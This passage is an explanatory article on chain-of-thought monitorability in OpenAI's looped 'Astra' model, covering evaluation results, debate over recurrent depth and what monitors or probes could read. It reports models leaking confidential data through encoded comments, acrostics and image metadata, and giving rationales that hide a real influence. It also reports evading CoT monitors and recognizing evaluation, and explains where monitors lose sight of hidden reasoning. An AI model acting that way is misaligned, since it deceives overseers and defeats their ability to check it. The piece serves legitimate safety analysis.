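- Process: on a problem that only a few methods can solve, which steps did the model take?
- Outcome: does the result have some measurable property, such as a coding solution that cheats its tests?

The score, g-mean², comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*. It is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of positive cases and clears 80% of negative cases scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0 because it clears nothing, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

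| What the monitor sees | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | lower at most chain lengths, with a smaller gap for long chains |
| Actions and final outputs only | higher |
| Everything | lower at most output lengths |

Monitors that could read the chain of thought still did much better than those that saw only actions. OpenAI found that most of the decline comes from Astra writing shorter chains, which often leave out or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. Astra also produces empty or nearly empty chains more often. On three tests, the gap largely closes when OpenAI compares long chains of equal length.

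The comparison at equal length helps explain the decline but understates the problem a monitor faces in practice, because users choose how much effort a model spends, not how many tokens it writes. At medium effort, Astra's chains are much shorter than Sol's, and Astra scores lower on almost every test. Chains of equal length may also come from different kinds of work, since a model that reasons briefly might write 1,000 tokens only when a task is hard or the effort setting is high.

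A gap remains even at longer matched lengths on two tests, one about destructive actions and one in which testers add a patient's opinion to a health question. The patient's opinion shifts Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gives a rationale that looks independent of that opinion. A longer chain doesn't help a monitor if it omits the real influence. On a set of impossible coding tasks, Astra's short chains were harder to judge than Sol's of the same length, partly because Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code modularization, while Sol more openly described it as a way to avoid the constraint. OpenAI does not take this as evidence that Astra was deliberately hiding its reasoning.

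The improvement in action-only monitoring is partly real. On two tests, Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the hint or opinion that had influenced them. On another, Astra scored better because it hid a leak less well. Both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods, such as acrostics and image metadata.

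AISI also tested Astra before release, and its findings appear in the same document. Astra's written reasoning is generally understandable, but it is more compressed than Sol's and contains more phrases whose meaning is unclear. Outsiders who use the ordinary interface see only a summary of the reasoning, and on long simulated cyber tasks up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers Astra's successor. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the card's overview lists GPT-6.2 Astra as better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, and as showing more signs of recognizing that it is being evaluated. The evasion result measures a model's ability to evade a monitor, so it does not by itself show whether scores in the non-adversarial tests have also fallen further.

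### Whether loops caused the decline

OpenAI says the architectural changes did not make Astra harder to monitor, or at least were not the main cause. Its system card says it is "quite confident" that they do not explain Astra's greater control over its own chain of thought, such as its ability to write it in a requested style. The card gives no experiment to support this. Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI and the first author of the 2025 position paper, made a broader claim on X, attributing the whole drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to the architecture or direct training pressure on the chain of thought. Pachocki, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, names three causes: models now mix reasoning with communication and tool use, they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining has made them smarter without any written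 reasoning.

These statements cover different things. Control over the chain of thought matters most when a model tries to evade a monitor. The decline in the non-adversarial tests comes mostly from short chains, which a model can write if it can do more without writing. AISI tested this ability by giving models competition mathematics problems to solve without a chain of thought. A person would need 30.9 minutes for problems that Astra solves half the time, and 3.6 minutes for those that GPT-5.6 Sol solves half the time, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

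Mowshowitz estimated that Astra's general capabilities would have predicted five to nine minutes, and suspects something else accounts for the rest. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, another critical post, describes recurrent depth as a more likely cause than memorized problems. Depth alone can't settle the cause, because if Sol and Astra are both within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth, Astra could be as much as four times as deep as Sol or no deeper.

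Two later pieces of work support part of OpenAI's account. draganover collected evidence that models which predict text better before further training can also do more without written reasoning afterwards, whether or not they loop. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reached the same conclusion in November, but it also found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Architecture is therefore a possible cause of the ability that shortens the chains. This doesn't show that Astra's loops had a large effect, since a small amount of looping may have contributed little.

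Geiping and colleagues trained a twin of Huginn that passes through its block only once, and the same kind of experiment could answer the question here. OpenAI could train a version of Astra without loops and measure the same 30-minute result on it. Removing the loops from the finished model would take less compute but, as with Huginn, would give an unfair baseline.

### The fear of a precedent

The strongest early reaction came from Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, who wrote that Astra's reported design "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He inferred from the article that Astra's looping was limited and that the model still relied on written reasoning. His main concern was that developers would scale up the looping until models reason almost entirely in latent states, which people in the field call "neuralese". He had also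 helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and said that the investigators had depended heavily on the chains of thought.

Others made the same argument about norms. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote before Pachocki's reply that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Wildeford called the use of recurrent depth "potentially reckless". Several experts told Kahn they were more alarmed by the prospect of other companies copying and extending the technique than by any effect on Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low, but said that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to help set up an industry-wide standard.

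OpenAI's researchers largely agreed about the danger of unmonitorable models but disagreed about whether OpenAI had contributed to it. Pachocki said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Korbak wrote that it would be one of the darkest days of the AI era if a frontier lab trained a recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable model at full scale, and that this had not happened. Micah Carroll, another OpenAI researcher, called for shared limits on how far monitorability may fall.

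OpenAI's commitment is vague. In the system card, the company writes that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behavior carries over to new situations, but it does not state the limit. It is also unclear how "within a factor of two" would work as a rule, since a model twice as deep as GPT-4 would satisfy it, and so would a later model that reached that depth by a different route.

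Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki was himself an author of the 2025 position paper, along with Greenblatt and Kokotajlo, and that the paper asked developers to evaluate and report how monitorable their models are. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, such a report goes to the AI Office, which oversees these models. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, argued that the law should provide for independent experts to inspect architectures, because people were trying to settle a technical question on social media with almost no facts. Pachocki has similarly called for mandatory safety standards enforced by outside auditors or governments.

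Whether other companies would use more loops depends partly on how much the extra depth improves their models. On general text, the gains shrink quickly. Under the scaling law of Schwethelm and colleagues, doubling the number of loops doubles the computation in the looped block but helps only as much as adding about 38% more separate blocks. Nanbeige's developers stopped at two passes for this reason. The incentive may be stronger on reasoning tasks, since Saunshi and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising with the logarithm of depth in the range they tested.

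Buck Shlegeris, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, warned that if OpenAI pushes the technique further, it could increase the recurrence massively. Results from published looped language models suggest that simply running a finished model for more loops would not deepen its reasoning. None of these models clearly improved when run for more loops than they were trained with, and Ouro got worse. A developer who wanted much deeper hidden reasoning would probably have to train for it, so a limit on loops in training would be more useful than a limit only on loops at answer time. However, the public models are far smaller than Astra, and looped puzzle solvers did improve when run for more loops than they were trained with.

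### Serial depth is a limit, not a measurement

Serial depth limits how long a chain of hidden steps can be, but it does not measure how much of that length a model uses. A looped language model's state may reach a fixed point after eight of its 32 loops, in which case the remaining 24 add depth to the computation graph but hardly any reasoning. If the block has four layers, the loop's nominal depth is 128 layers, but its useful depth is closer to 32.

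Depth also doesn't measure the amount of hidden work, because a wide model can do a lot in parallel between two tokens without being deep. Making the model deeper adds steps that depend on one another. These steps matter most for monitoring when a plan needs several stages, each based on the result of the last.

The bound depends on how the model stores its memory of earlier tokens. If each loop has its own memory, information gains no depth as it moves from token to token. If the model keeps only the last loop's memory, a chain of hidden steps can run through all the loops of one token and continue through all the loops of the next. With eight loops per token and 100 tokens, the longest chain grows from eight loops to 800, and none of its intermediate results has to appear in the text.

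A model trained with separate memory for each loop probably hasn't learned to use such a chain, but one trained with shared memory might have. Sharing memory makes looped models cheaper to run, so developers have a commercial reason to adopt it. Pachocki's figure covers this case only if OpenAI counted depth across tokens, and his post did not explain how OpenAI counted.

### What the dynamics mean for a monitor

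How a state moves determines which parts of it a monitor would need to read.

| Behaviour of a token's state | What a monitor needs to read |
|---|---|
| settles after a few loops | the states up to that point, since the later ones are nearly copies |
| circles | one full cycle |
| drifts | every state, unless the model ignores the direction of the drift |
| stays near one answer, then moves to another | every state up to the switch, because the last one may show only the winner |

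If Astra's states settle quickly, little is hidden in the later loops, and a monitor could concentrate on the end state. Running one more loop would confirm that this state had stopped changing. It would contain what the loops had concluded but not the reasons, because a settled state keeps little record of the path to it. A model that briefly considered the right answer and then settled on a deliberately wrong one might keep no trace of the right answer in its final state. This loss hardly matters for predicting what the model will do next, because a forgotten state can't influence later steps, but it matters a great deal to an investigator who wants to know whether a wrong answer was deliberate.

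When each loop has separate memory, the model also passes on more than the end state, because later tokens read the unfinished states of earlier tokens as well as the final ones. Sharing the last loop's memory removes these extra channels, so the monitor has only one set of states per token to read. Sharing also lengthens the hidden chain.

If the path to the final state matters, a monitor needs the state after every loop. With Huginn's dimensions, for example, one token's state is 5,280 numbers of two bytes each, or about 10.6 kilobytes. For a 10,000-token response, the final states take about 106 megabytes, and the states after all 32 loops take 3.4 gigabytes. Storing that much is practical for a suspicious case but expensive for every conversation.

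A developer does not have to store these states, though, because a deterministic loop produces them again from the same text. An investigator who has the weights can replay a response later and inspect any loop. The replay requires the exact text, the same version of the weights and, for a model like Huginn that starts from noise, the random seed. Small rounding differences between machines matter little if the state settles, because an attractor corrects them. They could matter a lot near the boundary between two basins, where the replay might lead to a different answer.

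Even with access to the states, someone has to interpret them. The attempts to decode Huginn's loops produced digits or unrelated words, depending on the layer and the method. Ouro's states are easier to turn into words because its training makes every loop predict the next token, which suggests that a developer could train a looped model to be more readable. But these predictions show only which word the model ranks highest after each loop, not why.

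OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists activation probes, which read a model's internal states, as the lowest level of the company's internal monitoring, below a model that reviews transcripts and an agent that investigates. In a looped model, the same layer produces a new state in every loop, so how that state changes across loops affects whether a probe works. Once the state has settled, a probe reads almost the same thing at that layer each time. Before that, a probe trained on late loops could misread an early state, just as a coda can.

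Probes also find only what they were trained to find, whereas a written chain of thought can reveal a plan that nobody anticipated, which is one reason to protect the text as well. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) reports that additional training can restore some of what monitors lose, by rewarding a model for writing a chain of thought that carries information about its output. The method needs no monitor during training, so it does not teach a model to fool one. Monitorability improved in all three models whose chains of thought the researchers had deliberately made less useful. For a looped model, such training could make the text a better guide to the answer, but it might not move the steps the model takes between tokens back into the text.
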